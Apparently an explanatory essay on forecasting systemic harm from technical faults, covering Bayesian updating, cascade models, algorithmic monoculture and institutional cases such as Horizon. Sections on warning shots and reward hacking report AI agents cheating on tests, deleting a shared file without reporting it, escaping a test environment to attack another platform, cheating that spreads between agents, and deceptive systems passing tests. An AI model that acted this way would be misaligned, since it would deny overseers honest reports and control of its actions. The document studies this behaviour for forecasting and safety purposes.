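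Others defend the method. Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) is to work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did take the earlier steps into account, and that he wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

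Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives exactly the probability that they all happen, provided each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The objection is that people may not be able to estimate those probabilities, and it is most serious when the steps share a cause that the forecaster has left out.

Other routes to the same outcome need a separate calculation. If a harm has ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Without independence, the total could be as low as 5%, if all ten routes depended on the same event, or as high as 50%, if no two could happen together. Sienicki and Sienicki write that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but that an analyst must check for alternative routes and shared weaknesses before claiming that the overall risk has fallen.

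Adding routes can mislead as badly as adding steps. TFD notes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* that slightly overestimating each of many separate routes makes the total far too high. Ten independent routes estimated at 5% each give a total of about 40%, but if each really had a 2% chance, the total would be about 18%. TFD rarely sees people do this sum explicitly. More often, someone just calls the case for a conclusion "disjunctive", meaning there are many ways for it to be true, and leaves the listener to imagine a large number.

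### The fault as evidence

Nobody needs to trace a chain of harm to learn something from the uninstalled demonstration copy. Let D be the claim that most document checkers on the market misread phone photographs, and suppose a forecaster gives it a 10% chance before seeing any tests. If D is true, the copy has an 80% chance of failing. If D is false, it still has a 30% chance, since some checkers are bad for reasons of their own. The copy fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new probability of D:

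P(D|failure) = (0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.3) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 0.23

Among 1,000 markets like this one, D would be true in 100, and the copy would fail in 80 of those. D would be false in the other 900, and the copy would fail in 270 of those. So only 80 of the 350 markets with a failure would have the widespread defect.

The failure has more than doubled the forecaster's probability for D, although D is still unlikely. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the failure would be if D were true than if D were false. If the copy had been equally likely to fail either way, its failure would not have changed that probability, however alarming it looked.

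A sensible next step is to test a checker from a different supplier. With the same likelihoods, and assuming the two results are independent given whether D is true, a second failure would raise the probability of D to 44% and a pass would lower it to 8%. Testing the original copy another hundred times could not change the probability in this way, because it would only confirm a failure the forecaster already knows about.

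D is a claim about software, so the forecaster needs one more calculation to reach a systemic claim. Suppose wrongful denials nationwide have a 20% chance of reaching some harmful level if D is true and a 2% chance if D is false. The demonstration copy's failure then raises the chance of that harm from 3.8% to about 6.1%, although the copy never harmed anyone.

AI models share some weaknesses. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks that work on one model also work on others. A forecaster who learns that an attack works on one model therefore has good reason to test other models, but not to assume that they will fail too.

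### Warning shots

Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for cases where people catch a comparatively weak AI system seeking power in ways nobody intended, and correct it. For example, a system might lie to its users, break out of a contained environment or gain access to computers without permission. Such an event is important even if it does no damage, because developers may have used the same training methods on other systems, including stronger ones. Carlsmith would prefer warning shots to come early, when the systems are easier to control and researchers have more time to respond.

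A warning shot can also make the larger harm less likely, if it leads developers to repair their systems, even as it gives people reason to worry. Soares doubts that society would respond well. He calls the coronavirus pandemic a $10 trillion warning shot and predicts that governments still won't end gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new and sometimes more dangerous properties. Carlsmith finds the example fairly convincing, but he points to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. These cases don't settle how society would respond, which probably depends on how visible the damage is and who profits from continuing the risky activity.

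They also disagree about whether a large warning shot is likely. Soares thinks that few AI systems could cause a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If he is right, waiting for such an event before acting would be a bad plan.

An absence of warning shots is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Carlsmith argues that more capable systems will be better at predicting which behaviour people will detect, so incidents could become rarer even if the underlying problem stayed the same. Suppose a safe system has a 90% chance of passing every test and a deceptive one an 80% chance. If a forecaster initially thinks there is a 10% probability that a system is deceptive, and the system passes every test, the forecaster should lower that probability only to about 9%.

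Observers can also agree that an incident was serious and disagree about what it reveals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test offline got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the agents were trying to find out how the test was grading them. They observe that the AI safety community has largely seen the incident as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and they look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity experts. A badly secured test environment could explain how the agents got out but not why they then attacked another company, so the attack is better evidence about the agents, while the escape is better evidence about OpenAI's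 security.

### Searching for faults

Bayes' rule gives the wrong answer if a forecaster ignores how someone found the fault. Suppose testers try 200 document formats on a checker that is basically sound and has a 2% chance of failing badly on each one. They will find at least one bad format 98% of the time. If they announce only that they found one, the announcement is almost as likely for a sound checker as for a defective one. A forecaster who started with a 10% probability of a widespread defect should raise it only to 10.2%, even if such a defect guaranteed a failure. The same announcement would be much stronger evidence of a widespread defect if the testers had tried only three formats.

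Collections of complaints have a similar limitation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, from sources such as the programming site GitHub and the forum Hacker News. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as negligible and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many times the same agents worked without trouble, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave. The 3.4% may also be too high as an estimate of how much misbehaviour is severe, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a clumsy edit. The reports are more useful as a list of behaviours to test for.

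A weak search can lead to the opposite mistake. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. One found cheating in 0.3% of the logs and the other in 3.4% of successful attempts. When Kouremetis audited attempts individually, 37.1% of the passes under ordinary conditions involved cheating. The three audits counted different things, so the search method may explain only part of the gap. Still, anyone relying on the lowest figure would have thought cheating was a minor problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and describes its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

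### How far cheating generalises

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that can help show how far a single fault generalises. One of the tests is for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, and it keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

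The models' results differed enormously.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The lowest score is above zero, so every model Gray Swan tested cheated at least occasionally, and the claim that AI agents sometimes cheat generalises well. But one model's cheating rate is a poor guide to another's, because the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Knowing the developer doesn't help much either, since the Google models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences between models may be due to chance. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude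 Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%.

Each score is also an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that scores 8% might cheat in 8% of runs in every scenario, or it might cheat every time in two scenarios and never in the others. In the second case, a company could largely avoid the problem by not using the model for those two kinds of task.

A low rate of cheating on one test may not carry over to harder work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that measured success. Some models rarely cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is within reach. Simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 88% without making the models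 less successful. The rate therefore depends on the environment as well as the model, and models could cheat more in an office with poor security than in a laboratory.

Honesty on these tasks also doesn't guarantee safety in other respects. Faisal notes that models rank quite differently on resistance to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these attacks.

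Many people care about cheating on small tasks mainly because it might point to problems on important ones. This inference appears in the headline of a TechRadar article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). It has some support. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating can spread between agents and carry over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Faisal also describes research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But a new problem is not necessarily a more important one, and agents may behave more carefully when they can see that a mistake would have serious consequences. Researchers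 could test this by giving the same agents matched tasks that differ only in their stakes.

Even if the rates carried over to everyday use, they would not show which model does the most damage. If a company gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 1,000 tasks in an isolated test environment, it would see about 630 cases of cheating, and it could discard the results and start again. A company would see about 8,000 cases if it gave GPT-6.2 Astra a million tasks in its shared storage, and some of the deleted files might belong to other people.

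## Models of how failures cascade

Some failures cause further failures that do much more damage than the first. Researchers in epidemiology, sociology, physics and finance have built mathematical models of how far these chains spread. Four of the models are simple enough to apply to the benefits offices. Their predictions differ on some important matters, including whether closer connections make a system safer.

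### Branching

Suppose the document checker wrongly rejects a claimant's payslip. Her food assistance stops, the housing agency suspends her rent support, and a childcare agency that relies on the housing agency's records cuts her subsidy. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If R is 0.8, 100 wrong rejections cause about 80 wrong decisions at other agencies. Those cause about 64 more, then 51, and so on.

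If each failure causes an average of R further failures, the expected total, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + ..., which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. At R = 0.8, one wrong rejection leads to five wrong decisions in all, on average, and at R = 0.95 it leads to 20.

When R is above 1, the expected total has no limit, but many chains still die out early. The chance q that a chain never ends depends on how much the number of further failures varies from case to case. Modellers often assume that this number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. A chain ends only if every chain that its first failure starts also ends, so under the Poisson assumption q satisfies q = 1 − e^(−Rq).

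| R | Expected total from one failure | Chance of unlimited spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 58% |

The last column assumes a single initial failure. With ten independent failures and R = 1.1, the chance that at least one chain keeps going is about 86%.

If the model wrongly rejects 2,400 payslips a year, as in the earlier example, this would lead to 12,000 wrong decisions at R = 0.8 and 48,000 at R = 0.95. Neither figure would determine S, which is a number of people. If every chain follows one claimant from agency to agency, at most 2,400 people lose benefits, however many each loses. The number of people grows only when errors pass between claimants, for example when appeals delay other people's payments.

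The model assumes that R stays the same at every step, that chains don't interfere with one another, and that there is always something left to fail. A claimant receives only a few benefits, so a chain of failures limited to her benefits must soon stop. "Unlimited" spread therefore means the chain grows until there are no more people or agencies to affect, or until someone intervenes.

Buffers are especially valuable when R is close to 1. Suppose R is 0.95 and the agencies start phoning claimants before suspending anything, which prevents a quarter of the further errors. R falls to about 0.71, and the expected total falls from 20 wrong decisions to 3.5.

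### Thresholds

In the branching model, each failure acts alone. But people and organisations often wait until enough of their peers have changed before they change too. An office might keep its manual check of rejected documents until several similar offices have dropped theirs. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, represents this kind of decision in four steps:

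1. Random links connect each member of a large network to some neighbours, z of them on average. Everyone starts in the "off" state.
2. One member switches on.
3. Any other member switches on once the share of its neighbours that are on reaches its threshold, φ. Nobody switches off again.
4. The process continues until no one else switches.

Suppose every office has a threshold of 18%. An office that compares itself with five others will drop its manual check as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. An office that compares itself with six will wait for a second. Watts calls members that a single neighbour can tip "vulnerable", and argues that one small shock can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable members form a connected group that runs through the whole network. That happens when

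Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

In this condition, pₖ is the share of members with k neighbours, and ρₖ is the probability that such a member is vulnerable. A member with k neighbours can pass a change on to only k − 1 of them, because the change came from the other one. The condition also includes a factor of k because well-connected members are more likely to be someone's neighbour. Dividing both sides by z gives R > 1, where R is the average number of onward links from a neighbour, with neighbours that aren't vulnerable counted as having zero.

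With a threshold of 18%, R is about 1.9 when members have three neighbours on average, 1.3 when they have five and 0.9 when they have six. The formula allows large cascades only when the average is between about 1 and 5.8. Below that range, the network is too fragmented for anything to spread. Above it, most members have so many neighbours that the failure of one makes little difference.

*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares how diseases and threshold cascades spread in networks whose members have similar numbers of links. A disease spreads widely when its infectiousness is above 1/z, where z is the average number of links per member. A threshold cascade needs φ, the share of a member's neighbours that must fail before it does, to be below 1/z. More links therefore make an epidemic easier to start, but they can protect a network against a threshold cascade.

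This protection can mislead observers. Watts ran 1,000 trials just inside the upper boundary, each with one initial shock. One shock spread through the entire network, and the others died out quickly. Nothing distinguished that shock in advance. An observer who had seen a few hundred harmless shocks would probably have thought the network was safe.

Watts also found that a network becomes less stable when its members' thresholds vary more, but more stable against random shocks when their numbers of neighbours vary more. He lacked the data to say which real systems behave like the model. His formula describes very large networks, so it does not apply exactly to the forty offices.

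The condition applies to one or a few initial shocks. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that if enough members switch at the start, large cascades will occur whatever the threshold. A software update that introduces the same fault in every office could therefore start a cascade that one office's mistake could not.

### Networks that depend on one another

Power stations need a communications network to control them, and the computers in that network need electricity from the power stations. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, study this arrangement with two networks of equal size, A and B. Each node in A needs one particular node in B, which needs it in return. Failures then pass back and forth:

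1. Some of the nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. The losses break A into fragments. Only the nodes in its largest connected part keep working, and the rest fail along with their partners.
3. These new losses break up B, whose cut-off nodes take down more nodes in A.
4. The exchange continues until neither network loses any more nodes.

A single random network keeps a large working core as long as its surviving nodes have an average of more than one link each. Two interdependent networks need an average above about 2.46, measured after the initial failures but before they spread. The table uses Buldyrev and colleagues' equations to show what happens when nodes start with four links on average.

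| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | Almost none |

In every row but the last, the interdependent networks look only somewhat weaker than the single network. An engineer who tested them with initial losses of 20% and 30% would have no obvious reason to expect total collapse at 39%.

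A network with a few very well-connected hubs usually survives random failures, but the same design can weaken a pair of networks that depend on each other. When the dependencies are random, a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node gets cut off.

Real institutions rarely depend on each other so completely. A benefits office that loses its connection to an income database could accept paper records for a week, while a node in the model would stop working immediately. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites a paper by Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, in which they found that weakening the coupling between networks can make the collapse gradual instead of sudden. A forecaster would want to know how many offices can work without the database, and for how long.

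### Financial contagion

Banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure causes losses at others. *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) presents a model in which contagion may be unlikely but extremely widespread when it happens. The model's mechanism resembles Watts's thresholds. For example, a bank might have €4 million of capital to absorb losses and €20 million lent in equal shares to other banks. If it lent to four banks, one default costs it €5 million and it fails. If it lent to ten, it can survive two defaults but not three.

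Spreading loans more widely therefore makes one default less likely to start a chain, but it gives any chain that does start more routes to follow. The example assumes that lenders recover nothing from a failed bank, an assumption that *Contagion in financial systems* (2017) attributes to Gai and Kapadia. If lenders got half their money back, the bank with four borrowers would lose €2.5 million and survive.

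*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) calculates how large a loss linked banks can absorb. Each bank earns *a* from its investments in normal times and owes *v* to senior creditors, such as depositors, who get paid before other banks. This leaves each bank with *a* − *v* to spare, so the critical loss for *n* banks is *n*(*a* − *v*), the spare money in the whole system.

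For example, suppose each of ten banks earns €12 million and owes depositors €11 million, so the system has €10 million to spare. One bank then suffers a loss. The table compares a system in which all ten banks lend to one another with one in which they form two separate groups of five. In both, linked banks owe each other enough for losses to pass between them.

| Loss at one bank | Failures if all ten are linked | Failures in two separate groups |
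|---|---|---|
| €4 million | 1 | 1 |
| €9.5 million | 1 | 5 |
| €10.5 million | 10 | 5 |

Linking all ten banks is better if the loss is €9.5 million but worse if it is €10.5 million. Economists had disagreed about whether dense links stabilise a financial system, and Acemoglu and colleagues showed how both sides could be right for losses of different sizes.

A count of bank failures does not measure depositors' losses. When one bank loses €10.5 million, separating the groups saves five banks, but that bank's depositors lose €5.5 million. They would lose only €0.5 million if all ten banks were linked, because the other nine would cover the rest. A forecaster who cares about households might therefore prefer the system with more bank failures, at least if those failures did no other damage.

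The benefits offices would face a similar trade-off if they shared appeals staff. If each office can handle 50 more appeals a week than it receives, the forty together can absorb a surge of 2,000 extra appeals a week at one office. At 2,100, queues would start to grow at every office, and offices that had no problem of their own would begin paying people late.

These models greatly simplify real banking. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) points out that Gai and Kapadia assume banks of equal size, and that real networks between banks look different. If some banks have far more links than others, the system is more stable when a random bank fails, but more fragile when one of the best-connected banks fails. The review also discusses whether lending between banks matters as much as researchers first thought. Banks can harm one another without lending, for instance when they own the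 same assets and one has to sell quickly.

### Forecasting near a threshold

In all four models, a small change near a threshold can determine whether a failure stays contained. This is a serious problem for forecasters, who rarely have a good measurement of the quantity that matters.

Suppose an auditor traces 100 of the wrong benefit decisions and finds that they directly caused 90 more. Her best estimate of R is 0.9, which implies ten wrong decisions in total for each initial one. But she has only 100 cases, so under the earlier Poisson assumption R could plausibly be between about 0.71 and 1.09. At the low end, each initial wrong rejection leads to a total of 3.5 wrong decisions. At the high end, each has a 16% chance of starting a chain that never dies out, and with 2,400 wrong rejections a year, at least one almost certainly would.

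The auditor would have to trace about 8,600 cases to estimate R to within 0.02. Tracing a case also takes much longer than testing a document, because she has to find out why another agency acted as it did. More tests of the document checker would not help her estimate R.

A forecaster who uses a single best guess for R will tend to predict too little damage. If R is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.95, its average is 0.725, for which the formula gives a total of 3.6. But the two possible values give totals of 2 and 20, so the expected total is 11.

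Precision matters much less when R is far from the threshold of 1. If R is between 0.2 and 0.4, the total is between 1.25 and 1.67, so a rough estimate is good enough. It therefore makes sense to first ask whether R could plausibly be close to 1, and to measure it carefully only if it could.

According to *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011), networks with the same average number of links can amplify the same shock very differently, so an accurate average may not be enough to forecast a cascade. Forecasters also may not know which model applies. An extra data link between two agencies gives errors another route in the branching model, makes each neighbour less influential in the threshold model, and could help or harm in the financial model. If the evidence doesn't favour one model, a forecaster can run several and report the full range of results.

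### One model in many organisations

In these models, all harm spreads from one part of a system to another. Parts can also fail from a common cause, without one failure causing another, and the two patterns can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a faulty update reaches one benefits office in the first week, two more in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth. The number of new failures each week would match a cascade with R = 2. To distinguish them, an investigator could check whether each office began to fail when it installed the update or when an office it exchanges data with began to fail.

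Computer scientists study common causes of this kind under the name "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define it as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The usual fear is that an unexpected change will make the algorithm fail everywhere at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

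In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can use its own staff's ranking or buy an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every buyer. If both buy it, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If that firm had used its own staff's ranking, it would often have got their first choice, who can be better on average than the algorithm's second. Under certain conditions, each firm does best by buying the algorithm's ranking whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither bought it. If the algorithm is accurate enough, buying its ranking no longer leaves them worse off.

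How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture. Measuring overall welfare can also miss harm to individuals, since a market could fill every job well while every employer rejects the same people.

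*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures that second kind of harm. It divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means that sharing has made no difference. Suppose a claimant sends the same payslip to agencies for food, housing and health. If three unrelated models each wrongly reject 3% of payslips, all three will reject the same person about 27 times in a million. If the agencies share one model that always treats the same payslip the same way, that happens 30,000 times in a million, and the measure is about 1,100. Each agency's error rate is 3% in both cases, so separate audits of the agencies would find no difference.

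Experiments by Bommasani and colleagues gave mixed results. Models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. But in tests on photographs of faces, models adapted from a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model) had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that the foundation model's much larger training data kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of one small dataset. They also found that failures overlapped more for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss people whom every system fails.

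Buying AI models from different suppliers does not guarantee that they will fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The newest models in the study date from 2024, but if shared errors have continued to rise with accuracy, today's models may have even more of their remaining mistakes in common.

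They also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuitable. In another simulation, where each applicant could take only one job, those who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose between several offers.

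Correlated errors also weaken the popular safeguard of having a second AI model check the first. If the second model had a 3% error rate and made its mistakes independently, it would let through only 3% of the first model's wrong rejections, and the rate of wrong rejections would fall from 3% to 0.09%. If it repeated half of the first model's mistakes, the rate would fall only to 1.5%. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader tended to overrate less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

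A common cause can also start a cascade. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that a compromised AI supplier can expose otherwise unconnected organisations. Failures may then spread through shared data and automated tools, along routes that a map of physical connections would not show. At the benefits offices, the shared model would cause the 2,400 wrong rejections, and the links to other agencies would determine R. Replacing the model would stop new wrong rejections, but someone would still have to find and reverse the decisions that other agencies had already made.

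### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Most of the evidence on cascades so far comes from equations and simulations, but Vaid observed a failure spreading between working AI agents. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents cheated by writing prohibited code to pass the faulty test, usually code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

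When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat, which gives stronger evidence about causes. When the cheat's acceptance was marked in the record as reversed by an audit, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. The reviewer did little to stop the cheating from spreading because the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could still learn from it how to pass the test.

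Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study spread over longer distances. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

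Contagion does not explain all of this. The planted cheater had six neighbours, only about 3% of the 191 agents free to vary their behaviour, so copying it cannot account for the 11% who cheated in the first round. All the agents also faced the same faulty test, which is a common cause. A separate experiment supports this explanation: 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though a cheater was again present. A forecast based only on the first problem would have badly overestimated the spread on the second.

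The results also varied by model. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If these results held in real work, a cheat could spread quickly through a team built on one model but not spread through a team built on another.

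The experiments had no human participants, so they do not show how caseworkers or managers would behave, and the 94% is not an estimate of how many officials would copy a colleague's shortcut. Vaid based the predictions on earlier research in which people broke rules more readily after seeing others do so, but the new results don't add to that evidence about people. Unlike the agents, caseworkers have jobs and reputations to protect and are not near-identical copies of one another. They also have friendships and loyalties that could make a bad habit spread faster than it would among agents.

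The findings apply more directly to institutions whose AI agents work together. If the forty offices gave their agents a shared log of past decisions, one agent might approve a payslip without reading it, and others might copy the shortcut once the log marked the case as complete. Document checking differs from programming, so the agency would need its own test. It could plant an approved shortcut in some logs and compare how agents perform with and without it.

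The agency could also vary the timing of an honest agent's warning. In one of Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when nobody had labelled the cheat. When the record already labelled it as accepted, 82% cheated after the same warning.

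## How institutions absorb or magnify a technical fault

The cascade models take the reproduction number or the threshold as an input. In a benefits office, people influence both, usually without realising it, when they decide who checks a result, who can switch the software off and who hears complaints. Two organisations can therefore run the same faulty software and cause very different amounts of harm.

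### What keeps a fault small

On the earlier figures, the forty benefits offices wrongly reject 2,400 payslips a year, or about 46 a week. If staff notice the problem within two weeks and someone turns the model off, the fault affects about 92 people. But the caseworker who spots the pattern may have no authority to stop the model, and the manager who has that authority may be worried about a deadline.

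Spare capacity determines how long each mistake lasts. Suppose the offices can decide 60 appeals a week between them and already receive 40. If all the claimants the model wrongly rejects appeal, the total rises to 86, and the queue grows by 26 a week. A claimant who appeals in the second week waits about six days. By the tenth week the wait is about a month, and after six months it is 11 weeks, although the model is still making the same error. If the offices could decide 90 appeals a week, no queue would form. Since S counts only losses of more than a month, the capacity to decide 30 more appeals a week could determine whether these claimants count towards S.

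An appeal can correct one file without fixing the cause of the error, so an office that never investigates why it keeps losing appeals could correct the same mistake 2,400 times.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody can easily tell who is right. Doubtful cases cost the agency money if it has to show that a payslip is invalid before it stops a payment, and they cost the claimant money if she has to show that the payslip is valid. To do so, she may need records that only her employer or the agency holds. Time pressure weakens all of these protections, because people in a hurry check less and put off investigating complaints.

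### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that each step follows rapidly from the last, with little slack and few chances to pause or substitute something else.

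A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a strange mix-up in one department rarely stops the others from teaching. An assembly line is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so one stoppage halts everything, and everyone can see why. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so several small failures can combine and do damage before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the design of the system, not because they are frequent.

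He also doubted that better management could solve the problem. Complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled procedures, and he thought an organisation could not fully have both. Adding safety devices may not help either, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to absorb technical faults. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described US aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a crowded deck with few serious accidents. Rank governs routine work, but under pressure decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck must halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior.

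This evidence is limited because the researchers chose organisations with good safety records, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. An aircraft carrier can also usually send a plane round for another landing attempt, which makes its operations less tightly coupled than they look.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at what was probably a bear climbing the fence. The alarm spread to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin a wiring error set off the signal for nuclear-armed aircraft to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Sagan concluded that the record of near misses fitted Perrow's theory better. But none of them led to an accidental nuclear war, and a defender of high reliability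 theory could cite the officer's intervention as evidence that organizations can catch such errors in time.

Perrow's theory lacks an agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so analysts may be tempted to call a system tightly coupled only after it fails. A forecaster can avoid this by estimating in advance how long people would have to respond between the first sign of trouble and serious harm.

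### Four documented cases

The next four cases involved accounting software, a security company's configuration file, a simple rule for selling futures and a formula for averaging income. None was a failure of modern AI, so they can show how institutions respond to technical faults but not how often AI will fail.

| | Horizon, UK | CrowdStrike, worldwide | Flash crash, US | Robodebt, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
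| Fault | Software sometimes showed losses that had not happened | A security update crashed Windows | A program sold futures without regard to price | A formula spread yearly income evenly over the year |
| First harm | False shortfalls in branch accounts | Computers that would not restart | A sharp fall in one futures price | Demands for money that people did not owe |
| Main amplifier | Managers and courts presumed the data reliable | Release to all customers at once | Fast trading across connected markets | People had to disprove their debts |
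| Main buffer | A group lawsuit | Backup procedures and manual repair | A five-second pause, then cancelled trades | A court challenge |
| Final extent | Many hundreds wrongly convicted, about 10,000 eligible for compensation | About 8.5 million devices | Cancelled trades in 286 securities | About 433,000 people |
| Duration | 20 years from first use to court ruling | Hours to days for most services | Under an hour | About four years |

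### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, its branch accounting system, in 1999, and there was good evidence of the local fault from the start. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, already knew the software could show false losses. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, complained almost as soon as they began using it.

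The Post Office nevertheless insisted that the data was reliable. It made postmasters pay for the apparent losses, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted many of them in England and Wales, although it was also the supposed victim. The courts applied a legal presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes. Postmasters had to find that evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled most of the technical records.

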